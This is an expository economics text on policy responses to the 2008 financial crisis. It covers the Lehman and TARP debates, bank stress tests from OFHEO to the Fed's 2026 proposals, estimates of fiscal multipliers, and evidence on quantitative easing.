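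Taylor doubts that the decision not to save Lehman explains the panic. He thinks the hearing showed that officials had no worked-out plan and that conditions were worse than people had believed. The government had also rescued Bear Stearns, let Lehman fail and then saved AIG without explaining why it treated them differently. Of the securities firms and banks surveyed that November, 94% said it was unclear how TARP would operate. In July 2008, Taylor had called for published rules on which firms could get help and how, modeled on the International Monetary Fund's rules for lending to countries in crisis.

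Other markets reacted sooner than the three-month gap did. Swagel gives these figures for commercial paper:

| | Before or on September 12 | During the following week |
|---|---|---|
| Overnight rate on asset-backed paper | 2.4% | 5.7% (September 17) |
| New paper lasting more than about 80 days | $13.7 billion | $2.4 billion (September 19) |
| Share of financial firms' new paper lasting one to four days | About 50% | Over 70% |

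The run on money funds was also under way before Paulson asked for TARP, and was one of his reasons. This timing is fairly strong evidence against Taylor's claim that the serious deterioration began only after the hearing. Libor may have been slow to show the damage because it relied on banks' reports, and few banks were making three-month loans. The timing does not prove that Lehman alone caused the panic. Mishkin thought AIG's collapse was the greater shock, since investors had seen Lehman's trouble coming but had not known how much was wrong elsewhere.

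Taylor's claim that the government made matters worse is more convincing. Swagel concedes that the way officials proposed the plan must have contributed to the sudden fall in spending. Officials could get the law they wanted only by telling Congress that disaster was close, and households and firms heard the same warning. He still thinks spending would probably have collapsed without TARP, perhaps sooner. His account also shows that conditions kept worsening after the law passed, when there was at least no longer any doubt about whether Congress would act. The capital and guarantees came nearly two weeks later, and the Libor gap then fell sharply. That could mean that banks had needed the money or, in line with Taylor's argument, that investors had needed to know the plan.

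Taylor's research with John Williams supports the choice to provide banks with capital rather than loans. They compared interest rates on interbank loans with and without collateral. The difference, which measures lenders' fear of default, explained most of the movement in the Libor gap. The Fed's auctions of loans to banks, which began in December 2007, had no clear effect on the gap. Taylor concludes that officials had mistaken doubts about banks' solvency for a shortage of cash. But the two are hard to separate in a run, because a bank that can't renew its borrowing becomes more likely to default.

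### Could the Fed lawfully have saved Lehman?

Accused of inconsistency over Lehman, Bernanke replies that the law left him no choice. Under Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, the Fed could lend to firms other than banks in "unusual and exigent circumstances", provided the loan was "secured to the satisfaction" of the lending Reserve Bank. He says Lehman did not have enough collateral. Ball (2016), in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers*, disputes this, using Lehman's accounts and the records of two official investigations.

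Lehman reported assets of $600 billion and debts of $572 billion. Other firms thought it had overvalued its property and private equity by $15 billion to $30 billion, which would put its equity between −$2 billion and $13 billion. Lehman was therefore close to insolvency, but the law did not require a borrower to be solvent.

Ball then considers the worst possible run on Lehman. Of the roughly $570 billion that Lehman owed, $115 billion was unsecured debt not due for at least a year, so it could have needed at most $455 billion in cash. Once Lehman had repaid its secured lenders, all of its assets, also worth about $570 billion, would have been available as collateral for the Fed. Those assets could have lost a fifth of their value before the Fed lost anything. Ball estimates that Lehman would more likely have needed $88 billion to stay open for weeks or months. It had at least $131 billion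 of assets that qualified as collateral under an existing Fed program for investment banks.

The Fed restricted Lehman's use of that program. It refused to lend to Lehman's London brokerage, although a week later it made loans available to the London brokerages of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch. It also prevented Lehman's New York brokerage from using collateral gathered from other parts of the firm.

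The collateral calculation is only as reliable as the asset values in it. Cline and Gagnon (2013), in *Lehman Died, Bagehot Lives*, argue that Lehman was deeply insolvent and that the Fed was right not to lend. The creditors' huge losses support this view, though the disorderly bankruptcy caused some of them. The smaller loan is easier to defend than the worst-case loan, since the Fed could have chosen the best collateral and left the doubtful property with Lehman.

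What officials said at the time is harder to reconcile with Bernanke's explanation. Ball (2018), in *Fed Discussions of Collateral and Liquidity Support*, found that officials discussed lending to Lehman at length before the bankruptcy but hardly mentioned collateral or the law. On September 23 Bernanke told Congress that officials had declined to commit public money because investors had had time to prepare. On October 7 he blamed a lack of collateral for the first time. He later said he regretted not being more straightforward in September. When the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission asked him how large the collateral shortfall was, he did not give a figure.

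In *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2018), Ball attributes the decision to political pressure and to officials' underestimating the damage. Swagel's account partly supports this. He writes that the Fed could in principle have lent against Lehman's unpledged assets, as it did with AIG, and that such a loan would not have saved Lehman but might have allowed a more orderly end. He recalls that the day of the bankruptcy "felt like a good day at the Treasury".

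Congress changed the law in 2010. The Fed may now make emergency loans only through programs open to many firms, with the Treasury secretary's approval, and may not use them to rescue a single failing company.

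## Stress tests before and during the crisis

The government's first purchases of bank shares had achieved "only temporary stability" (OCC, 2010) because nobody knew how much more the banks would lose. In February 2009, US regulators set out to estimate those losses with a stress test of the 19 largest banking groups. They could learn from one earlier American stress test, which set capital requirements for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Both companies passed it until shortly before they collapsed.

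### From a scenario to a capital requirement

A stress test starts with a scenario, such as two years of rising unemployment and falling house prices. Models and expert judgment turn the scenario into a loss rate for each type of loan. The tester then subtracts the losses from the bank's capital, adds the income the bank would still earn, and compares the result with a target. Ignoring tax,

shortfall = target ratio × risk-weighted assets − (capital + income − losses)

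Suppose a bank has $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, $80 billion of loans and $6 billion of capital. If it loses 9% of its loans, or $7.2 billion, and earns $3 billion, it has $1.8 billion of capital left. A capital target of 4% of risk-weighted assets requires $4 billion, so the bank must raise $2.2 billion. With a loss rate of 6%, it would have $4.2 billion left and would pass.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

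A 1992 law required the housing regulator OFHEO to test whether Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could survive ten years of bad conditions in the housing and bond markets. The test took effect in 2002. In a paper published in the series *Fannie Mae Papers*, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and two co-authors concluded that the risk of insolvency for a company meeting the standard was "effectively zero".

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac reported more capital than their regulator's stress test required in all 24 quarters up to June 2008. The government took them over that September, and they eventually needed $187.5 billion from the Treasury. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) reconstructs the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which were about three-quarters of the companies' business.

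OFHEO had estimated its default model from loans made between 1979 and 1997, and it never updated the estimates. Even when Frame and colleagues gave the model the actual path of house prices and interest rates, defaults during the crisis were four to five times what it predicted. For the end of 2007, it predicted that about 0.5% of the loans would default within two years, and about 2% did.

One reason for the model's errors was that small down payments had come to predict default much more strongly. In data from before 2000, borrowers who put down less than 10% were about four times as likely to default as those who put down at least 40%. In data from 2001 to 2008, they were 16 times as likely. Re-estimating the model every quarter would have cut its errors after 2006 by about half. Adding local unemployment and county house prices would have improved it further, but adding credit scores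 and loan documentation would have made little difference.

The scenario was also too mild. OFHEO used the path of house prices in Texas and three neighboring states from 1984 to 1993. Prices there rose by 2% over the first two and a half years and then fell 11% from their peak. During the crisis, national prices fell 18% on OFHEO's own index. Loans are most likely to default in their first few years, so the early rise in the scenario protected new loans when they were most vulnerable.

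The table shows when expected losses would first have exceeded 0.45% of the mortgages, the minimum capital the law already required for loan guarantees.

| Default model | With OFHEO's house prices | With actual house prices after 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Re-estimated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | About the first quarter of 2007 |
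| Re-estimated, with added variables | Second quarter of 2007 | Third quarter of 2006 |

The last column relies on hindsight, since nobody in 2006 knew how prices would move. Frame and colleagues don't blame OFHEO for failing to imagine such a large fall, and they note that a scenario harsh enough to rule out any failure might cost more than it was worth. The middle column is fairer to OFHEO but still shows that routine maintenance would have given more than a year's extra warning.

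Even the best version gave no warning during most of the boom. It implied that the companies could have survived the same housing bust two years earlier with no capital, which Frame and colleagues find implausible. The test covered only loans already on the books, and more than half of the companies' mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. By the time those loans appeared in the test, house prices were about to fall or already falling. Forcing the companies to raise capital or shrink at that point might have reduced mortgage lending and made the crisis worse.

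Frame and colleagues suggest two reasons why OFHEO left the model alone. The law required a test that anyone with the data could reproduce, so OFHEO had published every equation and estimate, and any important change would have meant another round of public comment. The companies were also politically powerful, and spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. After OFHEO investigated Fannie Mae's accounts, OFHEO's initial budget for 2005 was made conditional on replacing its director. The explanation is plausible but hard to prove, and OFHEO did make technical amendments to the rule in 2006.

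### Nineteen banks in 2009

The 2009 test covered all US banking groups with more than $100 billion of assets. Together they held two-thirds of the banking system's assets. *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (Federal Reserve, 2009) describes how regulators took their baseline from private forecasts made that February and added a "more adverse" scenario.

| | Baseline, 2009 | Baseline, 2010 | Adverse, 2009 | Adverse, 2010 |
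|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of output | −2.0% | 2.1% | −3.3% | 0.5% |
| Average unemployment | 8.4% | 8.8% | 8.9% | 10.3% |
| Change in house prices | −14% | −4% | −22% | −7% |

Based on forecast errors since the late 1970s, the regulators estimated a roughly 10% chance that unemployment would be that high in 2010. They stressed that the scenario was not a worst case. Critics thought it too mild, and the economy moved towards it during the test. By late April, forecasters expected unemployment to average 9.3% in 2010.

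The regulators gave the banks a range of loss rates for each type of loan, and the banks submitted their own estimates. More than 150 examiners, economists and other staff then compared the submissions with one another and with independent calculations. For the five firms with the largest trading operations, they also estimated the losses from a repeat of the market shocks of late 2008.

The Federal Reserve estimated in its May 7 overview that the banks would lose $599.2 billion over two years in the adverse scenario. They would lose 9.1% of their loans, a higher share than in any two years since 1921, including the worst of the Great Depression. After adding to their reserves, they would have $362.9 billion of income to absorb the total losses.

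Each bank had to finish 2010 with common equity, the capital supplied by ordinary shareholders, of at least 4% of its risk-weighted assets. A broader measure of capital, which included preferred shares, had to be at least 6%. Ten of the 19 banks fell short, by $185 billion in total. Asset sales, exchanges of preferred shares for common ones, and better earnings in early 2009 had already covered $110.4 billion, leaving $74.6 billion to raise. Bank of America needed the most, $33.9 billion. Citigroup's shortfall dropped from $92.6 billion to $5.5 billion, partly because investors and the government were to exchange preferred shares for common ones. These exchanges improve the quality of a bank's capital but bring in no new money.

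### The adverse scenario and the outcome

Unemployment averaged 9.3% in 2009, higher than in the adverse scenario, and 9.6% in 2010, which was lower. House prices in the large cities that the scenario used fell by only a few percent in 2009, compared with the 22% the scenario assumed.

*Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2010), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, compared the banks' 2009 losses with half of the two-year loss rates that regulators had given them.

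| Type of loan | Half of the adverse two-year rate | Actual loss rate in 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| First mortgages | 3.5–4.25% | 1.9% |
| Second mortgages | 6–8% | 4.4% |
| Business loans | 2.5–4% | 2.5% |
| Commercial property | 4.5–6% | 2.3% |
| Credit cards | 9–10% | 10.1% |

Halving the two-year rates is crude because losses rarely arrive evenly, but the pattern of losses fits the economy. Credit card losses, which depend heavily on jobs, were slightly above the range, while mortgage losses were far below it. The banks also made gains on securities and trading, where the regulators had allowed for about $135 billion of losses. The main exception was GMAC, a car lender, which in several categories lost more in one year than the regulators had allowed for in two.

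These results can't show whether the model would have worked in the adverse scenario, since house prices never followed it. The model also had obvious gaps. It valued most loans by expected repayments rather than market prices. It included forced sales of some damaged securities at the low prices of late 2008, but not the further price falls those sales could cause.

Like OFHEO, the regulators left out new lending. During the boom, this omission had kept the worst loans out of OFHEO's test. In 2009 it probably made the regulators' test harsher, because banks had tightened their standards and new loans were safer than old ones.

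### Why the 2009 test calmed investors

Bernanke (2009), in *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, argued that investors had lost confidence partly because the range of possible loss rates was unusually wide. On this view, even a rough estimate could help if it narrowed the range, but it had to be public and investors had to believe the scenario was severe enough. Revealing a capital shortfall could also start a run unless someone was ready to cover the shortfall, so the Treasury promised to provide capital to any bank that couldn't raise enough privately.

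Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*, used share prices to look for the moments when investors learned something. They first estimated how each bank's shares normally moved with an index of financial shares:

expected return = α + β × return on the index

The study added up "abnormal" returns, the difference between actual and expected returns, over three days around each event. It compared the publicly traded banks that turned out to need capital with those that did not.

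| Event in 2009 | Banks that needed capital | Banks that did not |
|---|---|---|
| February 10: test announced | No clear reaction | No clear reaction |
| February 23–25: terms of the capital promise explained | Large gains | No significant reaction |
| April 24: methods published | No clear reaction | No clear reaction |
| May 7: results published | Gains | No clear reaction |

Investors therefore seem to have worked out by late February which banks were short of capital, but not by how much. Peristiani and colleagues found that, after allowing for what investors had expected, banks with larger shortfalls had worse returns when the results came out. Weak banks as a group gained because the total shortfall was smaller than the $100 billion to $200 billion analysts had predicted.

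The February reaction is the best evidence that the government's promise helped, because regulators had not yet published any loss estimates. The cost of insuring weaker banks' debt fell by about 0.3 to 0.45 percentage points more than for stronger banks. In the same three days, however, Bernanke told Congress that he saw no reason to nationalize banks. Peristiani and colleagues attribute part of the relief to his remarks, since nationalization could also have hurt creditors, while the terms of new capital mattered mainly to shareholders.

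The study covers only 18 banks, and its authors worked at the New York Fed, part of the Federal Reserve System, which led the test. They estimated α and β using data from the year to June 2007, before the crisis. If weak banks' shares had since become more sensitive to the market, some of the gains the study counts as abnormal simply reflected market movements. Because the study measures returns against other financial shares, it can't detect a recovery in confidence that lifted the whole sector.

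The day after the stress test results came out, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley together raised more than $16 billion. Nine of the ten banks with shortfalls met their targets without new government money. The exception was GMAC, which received $3.8 billion from the car industry rescue fund. The Treasury closed the program it had promised in February without investing any money through it, which is roughly what Caballero and Krishnamurthy's model would suggest happens when people believe such a promise.

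European regulators published detailed stress test results in July 2010 but adopted less of the rest of the American approach. According to GAO, many observers thought the American example had helped persuade them to publish. Seven of the 91 banks tested failed, with a combined shortfall of only €3.5 billion. Ireland's two largest banks passed, four months before the country needed its bailout. The test counted losses on government bonds only if a bank held them for trading, although investors were most worried about governments defaulting. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed another test in July 2011 and needed a rescue that October.

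Each European government also had to support its own banks, and investors doubted that some could afford to. Publishing results was evidently not enough to restore confidence. The European tests lacked both a convincing scenario and a reliable common source of capital, so we can't tell from the comparison which mattered more.

### Should regulators publish their models?

The Fed now runs a stress test every year and uses it to set an extra capital requirement for each large bank. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) proposed to publish its models and each year's scenarios for comment. According to a Federal Reserve staff memo, the documents would generally include the models' equations, variables and coefficients. The board voted 6–1 to seek comment, according to GRIP's *Fed votes to publish supervisory stress test models*.

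Hintze (2026) reports in *Fed's Stress-Test Transparency Proposals Seen as 'Step in the Right Direction'* that the largest banks had wanted such changes for years. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's head of supervision, argues that comments will help the Fed correct deficiencies in its models and make it more accountable. Another argument is fairness, since a bank that must hold billions of dollars more in capital because of a calculation should be able to check it.

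Opponents of publishing the models fear that banks will tailor their portfolios to them. Suppose a published model assigns a 4% loss rate to a type of loan that would actually lose 10%. A bank could move $10 billion into those loans from others whose 10% loss rate is modeled correctly. Its projected losses would fall by $600 million, but it would be no safer. If several banks did this, they would hold similar loans with the same underestimated risk. Fed governor Michael Barr warned that disclosure would make the tests weaker and less credible and could encourage banks to hold less capital, according to AllMind's summary of the proposal.

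Banks can exploit published models, as bankers did when they used the rating agencies' models to find high-yielding securities. The success of the 2009 test is weak evidence for publishing stress-test models in full, because the regulators published their results and general methods but not the full equations. Some banks complained to GAO that they couldn't tell how the regulators had calculated losses.

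OFHEO's experience also casts doubt on the claim that public comment will find a model's faults. Its equations were public for years while its estimates became outdated. Banks have a strong incentive to point out when a model's loss rate is too high, but little incentive to point out when it is too low. The Fed, by contrast, expects to keep revising its models and to seek comment on material changes. How quickly it can revise them when lending standards change is probably more important than whether the equations are secret. Publishing the equations after each test and changing them before the next would let outsiders check them while making them harder for banks to exploit.

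In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) completed that year's scenarios but kept banks' existing stress-test requirements until 2027, when it can use models revised after public comment. The Fed made several changes to its published draft scenarios in response to comments and newer financial data, according to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*. In the adverse scenario, unemployment peaked at 10% and large banks lost more than $708 billion, but their combined capital ratio fell by only 1.6 percentage points, according to the Federal Reserve's June 2026 results.

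## Fiscal stimulus and central bank asset purchases

Rescuing the banks did not replace the spending that households and firms had cut, and by January 2009 the Federal Reserve had lowered its main interest rate almost to zero. The government could still spend more or tax less, and the Fed could buy large amounts of bonds. Economists' models gave very different estimates of what fiscal stimulus would achieve, and the standard theory of bond purchases predicted that they would have no effect.

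### The January 2009 forecast

On January 10, 2009, Christina Romer and Jared Bernstein, advisers to President-elect Barack Obama, published a forecast of the jobs that a stimulus of just over $775 billion would create. They first forecast the economy without the plan, with unemployment at 8.8% at the end of 2010. To each part of the plan, they then applied a fiscal multiplier, which is the change in national output for each dollar of extra government spending or tax cuts. They assumed that each 1% of extra output meant about a million more jobs.

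They calculated the multipliers by averaging results from the Fed's FRB/US model and a private forecasting firm. They assumed the Fed would keep its interest rate unchanged because the rate was already near zero. The table shows how a lasting stimulus worth 1% of output affects output.

| | First quarter | Fourth quarter | Eighth quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government purchases | 1.05% | 1.44% | 1.57% |
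| Tax cuts | 0% | 0.66% | 0.99% |

Other parts of the plan needed extra assumptions. Romer and Bernstein guessed that state governments would use 60 cents of each dollar of federal aid to avoid spending cuts and 30 cents to avoid tax increases. After two years, a dollar of aid would therefore raise output by about $1.24 (0.6 × 1.57 + 0.3 × 0.99). They assumed that tax breaks for business investment would have a quarter of the effect of government purchases, and admitted to "considerable uncertainty" about that estimate.

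The plan was projected to raise output by 3.7% and add about 3.7 million jobs by the end of 2010. A chart showed unemployment peaking at about 8% with the plan and 9% without it. Congress passed a similar law in February, and unemployment reached 10% in October. Critics soon quoted the 9% figure against the law, including de Rugy and Jones in *Will the Stimulus Bill Crowd Out Good Economics?*

### One outcome, two explanations

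Unemployment averaged 9.5% in the last quarter of 2010, when the forecast had put it at 7.0% with the plan. The size of the error in the baseline depends on what the law is assumed to have achieved:

| Assumed effect of the law on unemployment | Implied unemployment without the law | Error in the 8.8% baseline |
|---|---|---|
| −1.8 points, as forecast | 11.3% | 2.5 points |
| −0.9 points | 10.4% | 1.6 points |
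| None | 9.5% | 0.7 points |

Every row fits the outcome equally well. Taylor (2018), in *Fiscal Stimulus Programs During the Great Recession*, makes the same point with an equation in which output equals the stimulus times a multiplier, plus everything else. People can conclude that the law prevented a depression if they believe the multiplier is large, or that it did nothing if they believe the multiplier is zero. Taylor thinks the law did little or nothing.

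Other evidence shows that the baseline was too optimistic. Unemployment had already reached 9.4% in May 2009, when the government had spent only a small part of the money. That was higher than the peak forecast without any plan, which even a multiplier of zero can't explain. The first official estimate, published at the end of January, showed output shrinking at an annual rate of 3.8% in the last quarter of 2008, and later revisions put the rate above 8%. Romer and Bernstein also mentioned in a footnote that some private forecasters expected unemployment of up to 11% without action.

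The multipliers could also have been wrong, not just the baseline. Two weeks before the law passed, the Joint Economic Committee's *Romer and Bernstein Analysis of Stimulus Effects* (2009) objected that the forecast gave no useful standard for measuring results and that the multipliers came from periods very unlike early 2009. Events bore out the first objection. The second was also fair, but it doesn't show whether the multipliers were too high or too low.

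### Why models disagreed about multipliers

The three-equation DSGE model described earlier shows how much depends on the central bank. If output consists of private spending plus government purchases, g, the model's first equation becomes

y = E(y) − (R − E(π)) + g − E(g)

The other two equations stay the same. Suppose the government buys extra goods worth 1% of output, with some chance each quarter that the purchases will continue into the next. Once they stop, they don't resume. The table gives the multiplier both when the central bank follows its usual rule and when it holds its rate fixed until the purchases end.

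| Chance that purchases continue | Multiplier under the usual rule | Multiplier with a fixed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.42 | 1.25 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 1.6 |
| 70% | 0.28 | 4.5 |

Under the usual rule, the central bank responds to the extra demand by raising its rate, and households cut their spending. With a fixed rate, households expect more inflation, so borrowing costs less after inflation and they spend more. The longer they expect the rate to stay fixed, the more this effect compounds. A multiplier of 4.5 is hard to believe, and the jump from 1.6 shows how sensitive such models are to an assumption that nobody can check in advance.

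John Cogan, Tobias Cwik, Taylor and Volker Wieland (2010) ran the 2009 law's government purchases through the Smets–Wouters model and got a multiplier well below one. Much of the spending came after the first year. Households in the model expected it and the taxes that would pay for it, so they cut their consumption at once, and private investment also fell.

In their simulation, the Fed's rate stayed at zero for only two quarters. Fed economist Lindé (2010) objected in *Discussion of New Keynesian versus Old Keynesian Government Spending Multipliers* that this was too short. He fitted a simple statistical model to the data available at the end of 2008 and found that people could reasonably have expected zero rates to last eight quarters or more. In that case, a well-timed stimulus of moderate size could have a multiplier well above one. He added that a very large stimulus would help end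 the period of zero rates, so the last dollars would achieve less than the first. He still thought the multipliers for the law's actual spending schedule were unlikely to be as high as Romer and Bernstein's.

The Fed kept its rate near zero until December 2015, so Lindé's guess about the duration was much closer. However, the models depend on what households and firms expected in 2009, and few of them can have expected near-zero rates to last seven years.

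Models also differ in the share of households that spend all the income they receive. *Effects of Fiscal Stimulus in Structural Models*, a 2012 comparison by Coenen, Erceg and colleagues at central banks and international institutions, lists this share for each model. It is zero in one academic model, 15% for the United States in a Bank of Canada model and 47% in a Fed model called SIGMA. If the government mails every household a $100 check and will raise taxes later to pay for it, all households in the first model save the full amount for the tax bill, while 47% of households in SIGMA spend it.

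Coenen and colleagues found that the models gave broadly similar results for the same stimulus under the same monetary policy. Multipliers were large for government purchases and for payments to households short of cash, provided the stimulus was temporary and the central bank kept rates down. Taylor draws a different lesson from the same study. Given the 2009 law's actual schedule of purchases and two years of near-zero rates, four of the study's policy models produced effects close to his own small estimates. The two readings are compatible, since a stimulus can work well in a model while a particular law works poorly because much of its spending comes late. Taylor's comparison also covers only government purchases, although about half of the law consisted of tax cuts and payments to individuals.

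*Clearing Up the Fiscal Multiplier* suggests finding the range of multipliers a model can produce before fitting it to data. A model that can produce only small multipliers will give small estimates whatever happened in the economy.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which provides Congress with nonpartisan estimates, dealt with the disagreement by publishing ranges. Its 2012 reports put the multiplier for federal purchases between 0.5 and 2.5. CRFB's *CBO Report Discusses ARRA Effect on Jobs, GDP Growth* gives CBO's estimate that the stimulus law had raised output by 1.2% to 3.2% in the third quarter of 2009. For the last quarter of 2012, CBO put the effect at only 0.1% to 0.6%, because most of the money had been spent by then.

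These estimates come mainly from applying multipliers to the amounts spent, so they can't confirm the multipliers. CBO's *Estimated impact of the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act on employment* (2014) says that later data on output and jobs add little information about the law's effect, since nobody can observe how the economy would have performed without it.

### Did people spend the checks?

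Tax rebates offer a more direct test. The US government had already sent out rebates in the spring of 2008, and Taylor shows that total disposable income jumped that May while consumer spending hardly moved. In his regressions, which allow for oil prices and household wealth, the rebates of 2001, 2008 and 2009 had no significant effect. But this test has the same weakness as the unemployment comparison, because spending might have fallen without the rebates.

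Jonathan Parker, Nicholas Souleles and two colleagues (2013) used the timing of the 2008 stimulus payments to measure their effect on household spending. A household's payment date depended on the last two digits of a Social Security number, which are effectively random. By comparing households paid earlier with those paid later, they estimated that people spent 50% to 90% of the money within about three months.

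Jacob Orchard, Valerie Ramey and Johannes Wieland later pointed out that if people really spent that much of their rebates, consumer spending without the rebates would have plunged in the summer of 2008 and recovered just as Lehman failed. They think about 30% is more plausible. That would still contradict models in which every household saves its rebate, but it would make such payments a weak stimulus.

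### Comparing US states

Researchers have also compared states that received different amounts from the 2009 law. But states in worse trouble may have received more, which would make the aid look useless or even harmful. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich and three colleagues (2012) largely avoided this problem by studying the part of the law that raised the federal government's share of the cost of Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes. States that had run large programs before the recession got more money from this change, however badly the recession hit them.

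They estimated that an extra $100,000 of this aid produced 3.8 job-years, where a job-year is one job lasting one year. That is about $26,000 per job-year. Daniel Wilson (2012) studied more of the law's spending and found that $1 million supported about eight jobs a year after the law passed, or $125,000 per job. The two figures measure different things, since a job that lasts two years counts as two job-years. In a 2019 review of such research, Chodorow-Reich estimated about two job-years per $100,000 and an output multiplier of about 1.8. Timothy Conley and Bill Dupor (2013) found that the law saved government jobs but may have reduced private employment, with a wide margin of error.

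Comparisons between states leave out anything that affects all of them equally. Suppose one state gets $1 billion more than another and gains 20,000 more job-years. If the prospect of higher federal taxes reduces employment in each state by 5,000 job-years, the gap is still 20,000, and the comparison does not capture that loss. It can also leave out benefits, for example when people in the first state spend their wages on goods from the second.

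The Fed's interest rate is the same in every state, so comparisons between states also leave out any rate increase that a national stimulus might provoke. That would be a serious flaw in normal times, but it matters less for 2009, when the Fed had no intention of raising rates. The evidence from states makes a multiplier near zero look unlikely, though it can't give a precise national figure.

### Forecasts made during austerity

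From 2010 many European governments cut spending and raised taxes to reduce their deficits. Olivier Blanchard, then the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and his colleague Daniel Leigh used the Fund's own mistakes to study the effects. Blanchard and Leigh (2013), in *Growth Forecast Errors and Fiscal Multipliers*, took the forecasts for 26 European economies from April 2010 and estimated

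error in forecast growth = α + β × planned budget cuts

The error is actual growth over two years minus forecast growth, and planned cuts (including tax increases) are measured as a percentage of output. If the forecasters had used the right multipliers, β should be zero. Suppose a country plans cuts of 3% of output and forecasters assume a multiplier of 0.5. They subtract 1.5% from their output forecast. If the true multiplier is 1.5, output falls by 4.5%, so the forecast is 3% too high and β is −1.

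Blanchard and Leigh's estimate was almost exactly that:

| Forecasts made in | β | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| 1997–2008 | −0.08 | No |
| 2010 | −1.10 | Yes |
| 2011 | −0.47 | No |
| 2012 | −0.36 | Yes |

This method partly solves the baseline problem. If forecasters were too optimistic about all of Europe, the error affects α but not β. However, the countries planning the deepest cuts may also have had other troubles that forecasters missed, which could still bias β. Leaving out Germany and Greece, which had the largest policy changes, reduced β to −0.78. Controlling for the later rise in the cost of insuring government debt reduced it to −0.84. Both estimates remained statistically significant.

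The equation measures only the gap between the true multiplier and the one forecasters assumed, and the forecasters had not written down their assumptions. Blanchard and Leigh inferred from earlier research that the forecasters had assumed a multiplier of about 0.5, which would put the true one well above 1 early in the crisis. The smaller gap in later years could mean that multipliers fell or that forecasters learned to assume larger ones.

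VoxEU, an economics website, published an update with data to 2015. It confirmed Blanchard and Leigh's result for forecasts made in 2009 and 2010, but found no significant relationship for 2011–2015 as a whole. It also cites OECD research in which the result depended on including Greece, and forecasters' main mistake was expecting the euro crisis to fade. The result is therefore strongest for the period when central banks had least room to cut rates, which is when the theory predicts large multipliers. Blanchard and Leigh warned that their result did not mean governments should never cut deficits, since the short-term harm to the economy is only one consideration.

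### Why bond purchases shouldn't work

The Fed announced its first large bond purchases on November 25, 2008, and expanded them in March 2009. By March 2010 it had bought about $1.7 trillion of mortgage securities, government bonds and debt of the mortgage companies. The policy became known as quantitative easing, or QE. The Fed paid by crediting banks with reserves, which are their deposits at the central bank.

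Five years earlier, Gauti Eggertsson and Michael Woodford (2003) had proved in *The Zero Bound on Interest Rates and Optimal Monetary Policy* that such purchases have no effect under standard assumptions. Suppose a bond will pay 110 in good times and 90 in bad times, and an investor sells it to the central bank for 98. With interest rates at zero, the investor now has 98 whatever happens. The central bank gains 12 in good times and loses 8 in bad times. It passes the gain or loss to the Treasury, which lowers or raises taxes by the same amount. If the investor pays those taxes, he ends up with 110 or 90, as before. He still bears the same risk, so he has no reason to accept a lower return on other bonds.

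Real investors differ from this one in several ways. The people who own bonds are not the ones who pay most of the taxes, and few of them adjust their investments to allow for the central bank's possible losses. Pension funds and insurers particularly want long-term bonds, to match payments they have promised decades ahead. Other traders could in theory supply substitutes for the bonds the central bank buys, but in late 2008 many were short of capital and couldn't borrow. Investors also value some bonds for more than their payments, for example because lenders accept them as collateral.

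The proof also assumes that the purchases don't change what people expect the central bank to do later. Eggertsson and Woodford thought a promise to keep rates low after the economy recovered could be powerful. Buying bonds may make such a promise more believable, because a central bank with a large stock of bonds loses money when it raises rates.

In January 2014, two weeks before he left the Fed, Bernanke joked that the problem with QE was that "it works in practice, but it doesn't work in theory." The joke is a little unfair. Economists had known for decades that the proof's assumptions were unrealistic, but they had no reliable estimate of how much that mattered.

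### What happened to bond yields

Part of the yield on a long-term bond is a term premium, the extra return investors want for tying up their money. Bond purchases should work mainly by lowering that premium. Researchers measure the effect with event studies, which add up the changes in yields on the days when the central bank made announcements about its purchases. Markets react to news, so most of the effect should come at the announcement, not months later when the central bank buys the bonds.

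Joseph Gagnon and three colleagues (2011), who had all worked at the New York Fed, studied eight announcements between November 2008 and November 2009. The yield on ten-year US government bonds fell by a total of 0.91 percentage points on those days. It fell by almost half a point on March 18, 2009, when the Fed said it would buy government bonds as well as more mortgage debt. The yield rose on January 28, when investors had hoped for such a promise and did not get it. The researchers also estimated the effect from how the term premium had moved with the supply of bonds in the past, which gave a range of 0.3 to 1 point.

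An event study assumes that nothing else important happened on the same day, but on December 16, 2008, the Fed also cut its main rate. The choice of days can also bias the result, because a researcher who picks only days with good news for the policy will find a large effect. Gagnon and his colleagues did include disappointing announcements.

The fall in yields on the day of an announcement also does not show how long the effect lasted. By June 2009 the ten-year yield was close to 4%, higher than before the first announcement. The effect may have worn off, or investors may have become less afraid of a depression and would have sold government bonds anyway. Jonathan Wright (2012) estimated that the effects of such announcements faded over a few months. Markets were also unusually distressed in the winter of 2008–2009, so the same purchases would probably have had less effect in calmer times.

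Researchers need a model of the whole economy to estimate how lower yields affect employment. Hess Chung and three Fed colleagues (2012) used the FRB/US model to estimate that the first two US asset purchase programs would lower unemployment by 1.5 percentage points by 2012. Their estimate relies on an uncertain figure for the fall in yields and on a model whose forecasts had badly underestimated the recession.

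### Larger estimates from central banks

Many of these researchers worked for the institutions whose policy they were judging. *Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) compared 54 studies of QE in the United States, Britain and the euro area. Papers by central bank researchers reported larger effects on output and inflation than papers by academics, and described them in more positive language. Central bank researchers who found larger effects on output later had better careers.

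Weale and Wieladek (2023), in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*, worried that the statistical method gave a few extreme estimates too much influence. Giving those estimates less weight makes some of the results statistically insignificant. Fabo and colleagues replied that they had examined the extreme estimates and found no reason to discount them, because most came from influential central bank papers in respectable journals. The critics had an interest too, since both had worked at the Bank of England and an earlier paper of theirs had found substantial benefits from QE.

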